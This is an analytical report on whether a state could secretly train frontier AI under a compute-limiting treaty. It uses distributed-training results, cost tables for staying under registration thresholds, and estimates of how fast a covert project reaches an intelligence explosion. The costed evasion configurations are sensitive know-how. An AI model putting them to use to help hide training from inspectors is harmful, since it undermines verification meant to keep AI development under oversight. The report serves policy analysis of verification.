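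Google aimed to keep very large legal training runs going and to make use of older chips. Both abilities would also matter to a covert project. A hidden stock would probably mix smuggled, diverted and domestically made chips, and a project that could tolerate the loss of a learner could also survive the closure of a site. But Decoupled DiLoCo gives investigators one possible lead, because all the learners in the published design exchange data with the same synchroniser.

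The method has also worked between real data centres. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

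These results weaken the case for treating fibre construction as a sign of hidden training. A project that exchanged gradients at every step would need cables like those in Epoch AI's study, but one that used Decoupled DiLoCo with a few medium sites might need no new cables. The evidence so far covers only small models, although Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with conventional training as models get larger.

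### What developers have built

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of the DiLoCo type, by Rahman's account. The company Covenant AI and the Canadian institute Mila trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's proposed limit on pretraining and about a thousandth of the computation for Grok 4. At least 70 participants contributed chips during the run, and an average round had about 17 peers. The organisers needed a scoring system to reject useless or dishonest contributions because anyone with suitable hardware could join, but a government using its own chips would not have that problem.

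Covenant-72B performed respectably, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. Covenant-72B did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it shows that the method works at this scale but not that it can produce a leading model.

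Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time on training. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, even though its contributors synchronised only once every 100 steps.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the download speed Lidin and colleagues give, 500 megabits per second. At that speed, a peer would need about ten minutes to fetch 2 GB from each of the 19 others. The figures would roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a peer's eight chips rather than to the whole peer, but then the connections were much faster than ordinary broadband. At 500 megabits per second per peer, a network like Covenant's would spend about a third of its time waiting, unless it used something like Streaming DiLoCo to train during the transfers. Rahman takes the 94.5%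 as confirmation that slow links need not hold up training, which may be too strong.

Covenant also falls just short of demonstrating training below the registration threshold. Each peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the ratings Rahman gives for that generation, eight of them equal about 18 H100e, slightly more than MIRI's limit of 16.

0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that, with help from China Mobile, it trained a larger model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. Despite the model's size, its training would have taken less computation than Covenant-72B's if it was trained on fewer than about 750 billion tokens. 0G Labs has begun to repeat the training in public and has promised to release the finished model and its benchmark results, which would let others check the claim.

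The most recent run was smaller but used more varied equipment. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an enthusiast for the technology, says that in June 2026 the startup Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips, in equipment ranging from high-end machines to gaming devices.

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade. A state with a hidden stockpile already has its chips, so the main uncertainty for a covert project is whether the methods still work with much larger models and many more nodes.

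### What small nodes can and cannot do

Memory is one obstacle. In Rahman's simulations, a node with the memory of 16 H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters. To train a larger model, several nodes have to split each copy of it by layers. They have to send each other intermediate results at every step, which brings back much of the traffic that DiLoCo removed.

Splitting a model's layers across sites becomes easier as models grow, because the computation in each layer grows with the square of the layer's width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has also compressed this data by up to 100 times. The largest models Pluralis had trained this way had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that would worry a treaty partner.

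Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which many nodes can do separately. They need a fresh copy of the model only occasionally, and they send back text instead of gradients. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

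Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to have performed worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the scattered hardware was the cause. Small nodes could still be useful to a state that started from a model it had finished before the agreement.

Maintenance would also be harder across scattered sites. Meta's Llama training run had about one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a node of 16 chips would have a fault roughly every four months, and 94,000 such nodes would together have about 720 a day. Restarting the machine remotely would fix some of these, but many would need a technician with a spare part. A large data centre has technicians and spares on site, while a scattered project would have to send them to thousands of addresses.

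### Who could afford many sites

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, argue that distributed training is less of a problem for governments than feared. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments can watch these companies and their chip purchases wherever the buildings are. Each site would still be too large to hide, and connecting smaller sites that could escape notice would require conspicuous fibre construction.

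The point about ownership applies well to companies. Frontier training takes a huge number of chips, and splitting them across sites doesn't lower their price or the number that must be bought. The point applies less well to a rival government, which can pay for many sites and would not report its own purchases.

The argument about fibre is weaker now than when Transformer published it. At that time, the largest DiLoCo model had 10 billion parameters, and Google had not yet trained across four regions on existing links. Heim and Pilz were also discussing frontier models, but some agreements would forbid much smaller ones. Covenant's average round used about 135 chips, which many companies and universities could afford, and a run only about twice the size would exceed MIRI's limit.

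Small nodes are a more serious problem for a strict agreement like MIRI's than for Plan A. Rahman's largest simulated network has 4,706 nodes totaling about 75,000 H100e, and Plan A's median hidden stock is twenty times that much compute. A state using all of it would probably find a few medium sites far easier to run than 94,000 tiny ones, but satellites can see medium sites.

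## How much training power is lost by spreading the work

Chips scattered over many sites produce a worse model than the same chips in one building, even if all of them stay busy. Rahman's simulator estimates how much worse. It starts from nominal compute, the number of operations that the chips actually perform on training, and reduces it in two steps:

local-equivalent compute = nominal compute × η

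quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. η (eta) accounts for the losses from training in many places at once, and χ (chi) accounts for the limit that small sites put on model size.

### What goes into η

Rahman gets η by multiplying up to four separate factors, η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act:

| Factor | Source of the loss | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
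| η_H | replicas train alone between synchronisations | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | compression makes the updates slightly inaccurate | 0.99 |
| η_rep | replicas diverge, and their average is worse than any single long run | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | nodes that share one replica compress the results they pass along | 1 if each node holds a whole replica, otherwise lower |

Synchronising less often loses little compute in the simulator. Rahman models efficiency as η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H, where H is the number of steps between synchronisations and α gets smaller as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps instead of every step loses about 9% of the compute.

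Compressing updates loses even less training power. The simulator originally assumed that updates could shrink 16-fold. After Covenant-72B, Rahman raised that assumption to 150-fold, with a loss of only 1%. The 1% figure is less certain than it looks because it relies on Covenant's uncontrolled comparison with other models.

Replica divergence is usually the largest loss. Rahman compares training to walking down through a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. If two replicas go down parallel valleys, the average of their positions may lie on the hill between them. The average gets worse with more replicas, and in the worst case he simulates, divergence alone wastes 85% of the compute.

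### Why small nodes mean small models

A 16-H100 node has enough memory to train a model of at most about 91 billion parameters, which works out to 14 bytes per parameter. The parameter needs only two or four bytes, but training must also store its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections.

For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. The usual rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Rahman's figures imply an optimum of about 25.

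Adding nodes gives an evader more computation but no more memory in each node. The model therefore stays the same size, and the extra computation can only be used to train it on more text. Such a model, which researchers call overtrained, keeps improving, but more slowly than a larger model would have with the same computation. χ measures this waste, which increases as the network grows.

Splitting each replica across several nodes gets around the memory limit, but it adds so much traffic that in Rahman's simulations it is worthwhile only for very large runs.

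### A run of 10^25 FLOP

Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute uses 34 replicas that synchronise every 19 steps over 100 Mbps links. The simulator gives η = 0.37. The formula for η_H gives about 0.94 and compression contributes a factor of 0.99, so replica divergence must account for the remaining factor of about 0.40 (0.94 × 0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37).

To end up with 10^25, the chips therefore have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations (10^25 / 0.37).

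Each node in this case can hold a model of 160 billion parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, that many operations would train it on about 28 trillion tokens, or 175 per parameter, which is seven times the optimum. The best model for this much computation would have a little over 400 billion parameters. The simulator sets χ at about 0.63 for seven-fold overtraining, which leaves a quality-adjusted value of about 6.4 × 10^24. A well-run data centre could produce an equally good model with a little under a quarter of the operations.

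### What it costs to cross the thresholds

Rahman looked for the cheapest hardware that would reach various levels of local-equivalent compute within about two years while keeping every node below MIRI's registration threshold. The nominal figures in the table are the local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Local-equivalent compute | Nominal compute | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
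|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-5) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

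The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment. They exclude premises, electricity, staff and the cost of keeping thousands of sites secret.

The thresholds in the table refer to operations used in training, regardless of the quality of the result, so an evader would cross them sooner than the table suggests. About 37% of the hardware in the 10^25 case, costing around $11 million, could perform 10^25 operations.

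Going from the 10^25 case to the 10^26 case multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only a little over three.

Much of the extra money pays for idle chips. In the three cheaper cases, the nominal compute is about 40% of what the hardware could do in two years at its full rated 8-bit speed. In the two most expensive cases, it is below 3%, probably because nodes share a replica in those cases, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for intermediate results to arrive over a slow connection. η excludes waiting time, which is why it looks better for a GPT-5-sized run than for a GPT-4-sized one.

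If the roughly 75,000 H100e in the 10^26 case were in one data centre and ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in two years. That is roughly 180 times the scattered network's quality-adjusted total.

Faster connections would make the training much cheaper. Rahman estimates that the 10^25 case would cost $12.9 million if each node had a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and $2.8 billion if it had only 10 megabits. His main results assume 100 megabits, which is less than many offices have, so in this respect they probably underestimate what a government could do. The delay before a signal arrives makes no significant difference, because sending the data takes much longer.

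### Could a hidden run match the frontier?

Rahman concludes that distributed training on unregistered hardware can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers repeats the claim and describes the costs as unappealing but not prohibitive.

Rahman's largest run has a local-equivalent compute of 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. But its quality-adjusted compute is 2.1 × 10^25, about a third of the GPT-5 estimate and the same as the estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

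The hidden model would probably still be much better than GPT-4. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms make pretraining about three times as efficient each year, so the same amount of computation can train a better model in 2026 than in 2023, provided the evader knows the newer methods. These improvements don't close the gap with GPT-5, because OpenAI had most of them too.

Rahman argues that χ penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily. Companies overtrain on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run, and running a model over its lifetime typically takes an amount of computation within a factor of ten of that used to train it. A developer can also partly make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer on each problem.

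This is a reasonable defence of the smaller cases. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, roughly one and a half times the optimum, and that is not generally considered a mistake. But the 10^26 case is overtrained 51-fold. The defence is also mostly about value for money. A small model may be better value for a company with millions of users, and it would save chips for a covert project that wanted to run many copies, but these savings don't make the model more capable.

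A better objection to the comparison is that the GPT-5 estimate is a raw count of operations. If OpenAI overtrained GPT-5, its quality-adjusted compute would be lower too. But based on the simulator, OpenAI would have had to overtrain the model about 26-fold for that figure to fall to 2.1 × 10^25. The company hasn't published the numbers needed to check whether it did.

GPT-5 is also a low bar. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Rahman's largest case reaches only a fifth of Grok 4's total in local-equivalent compute, and about a twenty-fourth after adjusting for quality. The phrase "near-frontier scale", which Rahman uses in an appendix, is easier to defend, at least if it refers to the compute used to train 2025 models.

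### How far the simulator extrapolates

Rahman says the main factors in η come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulator extrapolates from them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. He describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic. Covenant-72B provides a check on model size, but its average round had only about 17 peers, so it is weak evidence about networks of hundreds or thousands.

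The estimate of replica divergence rests on Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one to eight replicas and measured the loss, a score for errors in predicting text. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. For N parameters and M replicas, their results roughly follow

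L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Making up for even a few per cent of extra loss takes much more computation. In this formula, eight replicas raise the loss by about 2.4% (8^0.0116 ≈ 1.024). To cancel that, the model would need about 28% more parameters and, to keep the two in balance, 28% more text, which together require about 63% more computation. Eight replicas therefore keep about 61% of the training power. By the same calculation, 34 replicas keep about 44%, close to the 40% implied by Rahman's 10^25 case.

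It is much less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. The formula above gives the same percentage penalty at every model size. But Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and those curves predict that training with eight replicas would overtake conventional training at around 10 billion parameters and be ahead at the sizes Rahman simulates. Their largest tests give some reason to doubt those curves. With four replicas, the penalty rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion, where the curves predict a small advantage. The researchers did not tune these two models as thoroughly as the smaller ones, so the increase may not mean much.

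Results on the gap between synchronisations also conflict. Charles and colleagues found that long gaps harm larger models less. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite for gaps of 1,000 steps, which had only a small effect on a model of 160 million parameters but a noticeable one on models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two smaller models were trained on different text, so this isn't a clean test of size. The conflict hardly affects Rahman's estimates, because the replicas in his main cases synchronise at least every 19 steps.

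### Tests with more replicas

Since Rahman's paper, two groups that share several members have gone well beyond 16 replicas, though only with small models.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas. With eight replicas, the loss was 2.4% higher than with conventional training, as the formula predicts. With 128, it was 16.5% higher, compared with a prediction of about 6%. Extrapolating from a few replicas was therefore far too optimistic in this test. An improved averaging method, which keeps a few strong directions from dominating the update, reduced the penalty to 9.7%.

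Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, then varied the optimiser, the rule by which each replica turns its gradient into a change of parameters. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, the standard optimiser, AdamW, gave a loss 12% higher than conventional training. The best optimiser, SPlus, gave a loss only 2.1% higher than its own result in conventional training. By the formula above, a 12% higher loss would mean wasting about 90% of the training power, and a 2.1% higher loss about a third.

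The 2.1% penalty makes SPlus look somewhat better than it is, because another optimiser did better than SPlus in conventional training. Measured against the best conventional result, the penalty is 3.9%, which would mean losing a little over half of the training power. That is still a large improvement on AdamW, and an evader could switch to SPlus by changing software.

Belilovsky and colleagues also offer an explanation for the loss that differs from Rahman's, which is based on parallel valleys. AdamW rescales each correction according to the size of recent ones. In a distributed run, each replica does this using its own small, noisy sample of text, and averaging the rescaled corrections gives a different result from averaging first and then rescaling. SPlus makes the noise about equally strong in every direction, so averaging many replicas cancels more of it.

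If they are right, replicas lose quality even when they have no time to diverge. In their test with 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, the AdamW penalty was 11% when the replicas synchronised every 30 steps and 9.6% when they synchronised after every step. Rahman assumes that synchronising after every step is the same as conventional training and carries no penalty.

This matters most for the 10^26 case, which has 2,353 replicas but a slightly higher η than the run with 34. The models are of similar size, so the simulator's higher η apparently comes from synchronising every 3 steps instead of every 19. In the newer experiments, the number of replicas and the choice of optimiser mattered far more than how often the replicas synchronised. An η of 0.39 for thousands of replicas therefore looks too high, at least with the standard optimiser.

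Tests on small models probably overstate the loss, though. In the test with 128 replicas, each replica saw only about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text, because the researchers divided a fixed batch among them. Large models use much larger batches, so each replica would have a better sample. Belilovsky and colleagues found that every optimiser they compared at both model sizes lost less with the larger model.

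### Data, later training and other gaps

Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of good text. He acknowledges that this is generous, and says the largest cases would need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The requirement may be larger still, because by C = 6ND, 2.5 × 10^26 operations on the 180-billion-parameter model in the 10^26 case would use about 235 trillion tokens, some 15 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on. The evader would have to repeat text or generate it artificially, and a model learns less from text with each repetition. χ does not include that loss. No one has tested distributed training with overtraining on this scale. Charles and colleagues tested up to 16-fold overtraining, with at most four replicas, and found no new problems.

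χ has its own uncertainty. The Chinchilla researchers fitted their rule to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman warns that the true penalty at larger scales could be higher or lower. Sharing replicas between nodes is another weak point. If each replica spans eight nodes and compression does as much damage as cautious estimates suggest, η_act falls to about 0.56. For a network of 2,000 nodes, this would cut quality-adjusted compute to about half of his best guess.

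Rahman simulates only pretraining, arguing that the later stages are easier to distribute. That seems right for traffic between sites, but a model that does well in pretraining may still respond badly to later training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes a test on a small open-source chatbot in which distributed pretraining matched the loss of conventional pretraining, but performance collapsed during the later stages. Returning to conventional synchronisation for those stages didn't fix it.

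Covenant-72B is better evidence here because it is much larger. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned it into a chat model that did about as well as conventionally trained chat models of similar size. Neither experiment shows how a model from distributed training would respond to the long reinforcement learning that modern systems go through, which would probably matter more to a covert project than chat.

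### Which estimates hold up

The result for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is robust. The training run needs only two replicas, far fewer than researchers have already used, and a model not much larger than Covenant-72B. If η were half the simulator's estimate, the hardware would cost about $3 million instead of $1.6 million.

Crossing 10^25 FLOP is also clearly feasible, since the chips would perform that many operations even if averaging the replicas worked badly. The quality of the model is less certain. If the loss from replica divergence were twice what Rahman assumes, the effective training compute would be about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Such a run would still be a serious breach of MIRI's agreement.

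The 10^26 case is much weaker because it depends on thousands of replicas averaging well and on more text than anyone is known to have. Even then, it falls short of GPT-5. Regulators can take it as a warning that SB 53's threshold wouldn't stop a very rich evader, but $3.8 billion is not a reliable estimate of what a secret frontier model would cost.

These losses would do little to limit a state with a few medium sites. It would need only a handful of replicas, each with plenty of memory, so both η and χ could stay close to 1. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight learners matched conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. A verifier who suspects such a project should assume it keeps nearly all of its training power. Satellites that could reliably find medium sites would still be worth having even if they never found a small one, because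 a state that had to scatter its chips across small sites would lose most of their training power.

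## How fast a hidden project advances while declared AI development is slowed

A covert project can partly make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. In today's market this soon stops being worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money can still end up with the stronger model. A slowdown agreement weakens all three reasons for waiting.

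### How long a secret run is worth continuing

Rahman estimates the longest worthwhile training run with a formula from a 2022 Epoch AI study:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the yearly growth rate of computation per dollar, g_S that of software efficiency, and g_I that of spending on AI.

The formula follows from assuming that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can decide only when to start training. A run of L years has to use the chips, algorithms and budget of its starting date. If these together improve at a rate g, starting L years before the deadline multiplies the useful training done per year by e^(−gL), relative to what would be possible at the deadline. The total useful training is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With an earlier start, the loss from using older technology is greater than the gain from training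 longer.

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. Rahman's two sets of inputs give:

| | Today: yearly factor | Logarithm | Slowdown: yearly factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.37 | 0.315 | 1.06 | 0.058 |
| Software efficiency | 3 | 1.099 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| Spending | 3.5 | 1.253 | 1.03 | 0.030 |
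| Sum | | 2.666 | | 0.493 |
| Longest worthwhile run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

Rahman chose the slower rates after corresponding with the people who drafted MIRI's agreement. The agreement aims to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but he assumes it would only partly succeed. Software accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining growth. If software stopped improving too, the limit would rise to about 11 years.

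With the same chips, a 740-day run performs about 5.4 times as much computation as a 4.5-month run. A single cluster of 16 H100s, which needs about two years to reach MIRI's limit on pretraining, would do less than a fifth of that computation in 4.5 months. An evader could instead use the extra time to reach the same total with fewer chips and so have fewer sites to hide, but each additional month gives the rival more time to find them.

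Rahman's cheapest configurations only just reach their targets in two years and would do about a quarter of the work in six months, so his claim that even six-month runs would exceed the legal thresholds by wide margins can't be true of them. The evader would have to buy more hardware. Rahman finds that seven nodes costing $6.3 million reach 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, so eight or nine of them, for about $8 million, would pass 10^24 in six months. This is five times the price of reaching 10^24 in two years, but still cheap for a government.

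The formula fits a state's covert project only loosely. It assumes that a developer who waits can buy newer chips, but once inspectors control the factories, a covert project is limited to the chips it already has. Better software is then the only reason to wait, and at Rahman's slower rate the limit becomes about two and a half years. A developer can also adopt some improvements during a run, so T is a guide to how long runs would last rather than a hard limit.

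### From a single run to an intelligence explosion

The covert project in Plan A is aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. This takes years of experiments as well as training, because a training run applies existing methods and the project needs new ones.

In the scenario branch where China attempts a hidden project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, so the project has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined.

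The scenario's agreement takes full effect early in 2030, and an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. One reader was baffled that the covert project seemed to need until about 2044, more than ten years to do one year of work. One of the scenario's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. Astral Codex Ten likewise puts the time to a covert intelligence explosion at "somewhere north of a decade".

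The delay caused by a shortage of compute depends on how much research slows when compute is scarce. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio holds for each further tenfold cut, a project with R times less compute takes about R^0.78 times as long, since 10^0.78 ≈ 6.

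For R = 200, this gives 62 years for one year of work, far longer than in the scenario. But the 200-fold gap treats all the world's AI researchers as a single team, and the gap with one leading company is more relevant. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the scenario team put the gap with the leading companies before the deal at about 30-fold. Since 30^0.78 ≈ 14, a year of work would take 14 years, and a project starting in 2030 would finish in 2044, the date the reader inferred. The scenario's model is more detailed, so the close match may be partly luck, but this simple version shows what drives the result.

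Another reader suggested figures for a cruder check. By the reader's account, a fictional company in *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario, uses 4 × 10^28 FLOP to create its most advanced system, with its chips running at 30% of their rated speed. At that speed, 500,000 H100e would need about eight and a half years to perform as many operations, and 1.5 million would need under three. The calculation assumes that the project's researchers already know which operations to perform, so the result is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

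### What could make the project faster or slower

Plan A's legal developers reach superintelligence in 2040, so the covert project has ten years rather than fourteen to get there first. In the simple model, it would succeed if a tenfold cut in compute slowed research by a factor of less than about 4.75. That threshold is well within the estimated interval for the slowdown. At the low end of the interval, the covert project would reach superintelligence in 2036.

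The authors put the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades by then at about 50%. The 10% depends on the risk of discovery as well as the project's speed, so it is a poor measure of speed alone.

**Size of the hidden stock.** The team member who gave the 30-fold figure did not say which hidden stock it referred to. If it was the 500,000 H100e of the branch, a leading company had about 15 million H100e. If it was the authors' median of 1.5 million, the company had 45 million. The choice changes the delay a great deal:

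| Hidden stock (H100e) | Years needed if a leading company had 15 million | Years needed if it had 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 29 | 68 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 33 |
| 1.5 million | 6 | 14 |
| 2.8 million | 4 | 9 |

In the first column, a median-sized project would be ready by 2036. A verifier who relies on the "north of a decade" estimate is therefore also assuming that inspectors have found most of the chips.

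The table assumes that the chips last forever. If 15% of them failed each year, the stock could only ever do about as much work as it would in eight years at its initial speed. A project that needed 14 years of work at that speed would never finish without outside help. At a failure rate of 5%, it would finish in about 21 years. Hardware failure could therefore protect the agreement as much as any of the assumptions about research.

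**Returns to compute.** Most of the stated uncertainty about the six-fold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Some indirect evidence suggests that compute matters a great deal. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon, a measure devised by the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete about half the time. Both the time horizon and training compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, where investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, these trends imply that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Taken literally, the model implies that a project with no new chips would eventually stop improving, except by copying other people's work.

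However, their model rules out the software-only explosion that the covert project is hoping for. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the argument that such an explosion would stall because AI research depends on large experiments, and calls it one of the strongest objections. If the objection is right, a covert project couldn't make up for its missing chips by running thousands of AI researchers, because they would all be waiting to use the same chips for their experiments.

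A scenario author said in another discussion that covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has already automated coding. Plan A starts about a year before that point. In the simple model, the delay is proportional to the remaining work, so if a leading company were six months from superintelligence when the agreement took effect, the 14 years would become seven.

A state could also skip some of the work by stealing a finished model. Plan A allows legal AI to reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, so one successful theft could give the covert project what it would otherwise spend most of its time trying to build. Plan A assumes that by January 2030 both countries are confident they can prevent such theft. The AI Futures Project argues that the date is not essential, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident, but they do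 have to agree at some point on whether theft is possible.

Distillation is a slower form of the same problem, in which the covert project trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without copying that model's parameters. The paper lists better ways to limit what a project could gain from this among its open questions.

### How leaked algorithms help a hidden stock

Algorithms are the hardest part of AI development to keep away from a covert project, and Plan A requires companies to publish theirs. The Consortium, the scenario's joint regulator, then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A covert project can use any of the published methods, including those the Consortium bans.

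Published research might make every chip 1.5 times as productive each year, the rate Rahman assumes under MIRI's agreement. A project with a thirtieth of a leading company's 2030 compute would then need a little over eight years before it could train a model as good as that company could have trained in 2030 (1.5^8.4 ≈ 30). If productivity instead tripled each year, as it has recently, the project would need about three years. If 15% of its chips also failed each year, it would need 14 years at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one.

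This is probably too pessimistic, because some improvements work only at large scale. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed, without giving a source, that this is true of about 90% of algorithmic progress. If so, a covert project could not use much of the research it read. One proposal is to encourage more research into algorithms that work only at large scale, since they help legal projects but not hidden ones.

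Leakage is also one of the main reasons Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets declared compute grow. As one scenario author put it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Publishing is supposed to help slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use immediately. A commenter who had interviewed one of the scenario's authors says he has since agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because researchers also like to publish.

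Growth in legal compute would leave the covert project far behind. The project would start with 1/400 of the world's capacity. If legal capacity grew as in the scenario, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, the project's share would fall to one in 40,000 and then one in 4 million. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the scenario author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that a covert project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects".

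If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the covert project only has to build one before 2040, however large the legal data centres have become. Keeping pace with legal AI development matters much more if the legal AIs can defend against whatever the project builds.

### Davidson's objection to growing compute

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the huge legal stock of chips would become the main danger if the agreement failed. The "dry tinder" is compute that companies are not allowed to use for an intelligence explosion but could quickly redirect to one.

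He reads the paper as estimating that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With 100 times as much compute in 2033, an explosion would be 25 times as fast, taking two weeks instead of a year. With 10,000 times as much in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. A state that broke the agreement could also immediately start using all the published but forbidden algorithms. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

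Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Under this plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips in them stop working unless China regularly sends them an encrypted message. China puts its data centres in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If either side cheats, the other can destroy the cheater's data centres.

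Davidson doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, a rival that needs several days to notice it, or to get past the cheater's defences, may be too late. He is most worried that the rival would decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here protect the cheater, because a rival that destroyed the cheater's data centres would expect to lose its own. The rival would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

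China would have another reason to hesitate. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. By Davidson's figures, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides carried out the threat.

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* commented that extra compute can't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they have. To compress a year into a day, a project would have to find ways around nearly all such delays immediately, without time to test whether they worked.

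This is a good reply to the most extreme figures. The ratio was estimated for a project that loses compute, but Davidson applies it to one that gains compute, and the two effects can be very different. Suppose that 44% of a one-year explosion is waiting that no amount of compute can shorten. Cutting compute tenfold would then stretch the year to about six years, which matches the estimate (0.44 + 0.56 × 10 ≈ 6). But multiplying compute by 100 would shorten it only to a little over five months. More capable AI would probably find ways to shorten some of the waiting, so the answer for 2033 is likely between those five months and Davidson's two weeks.

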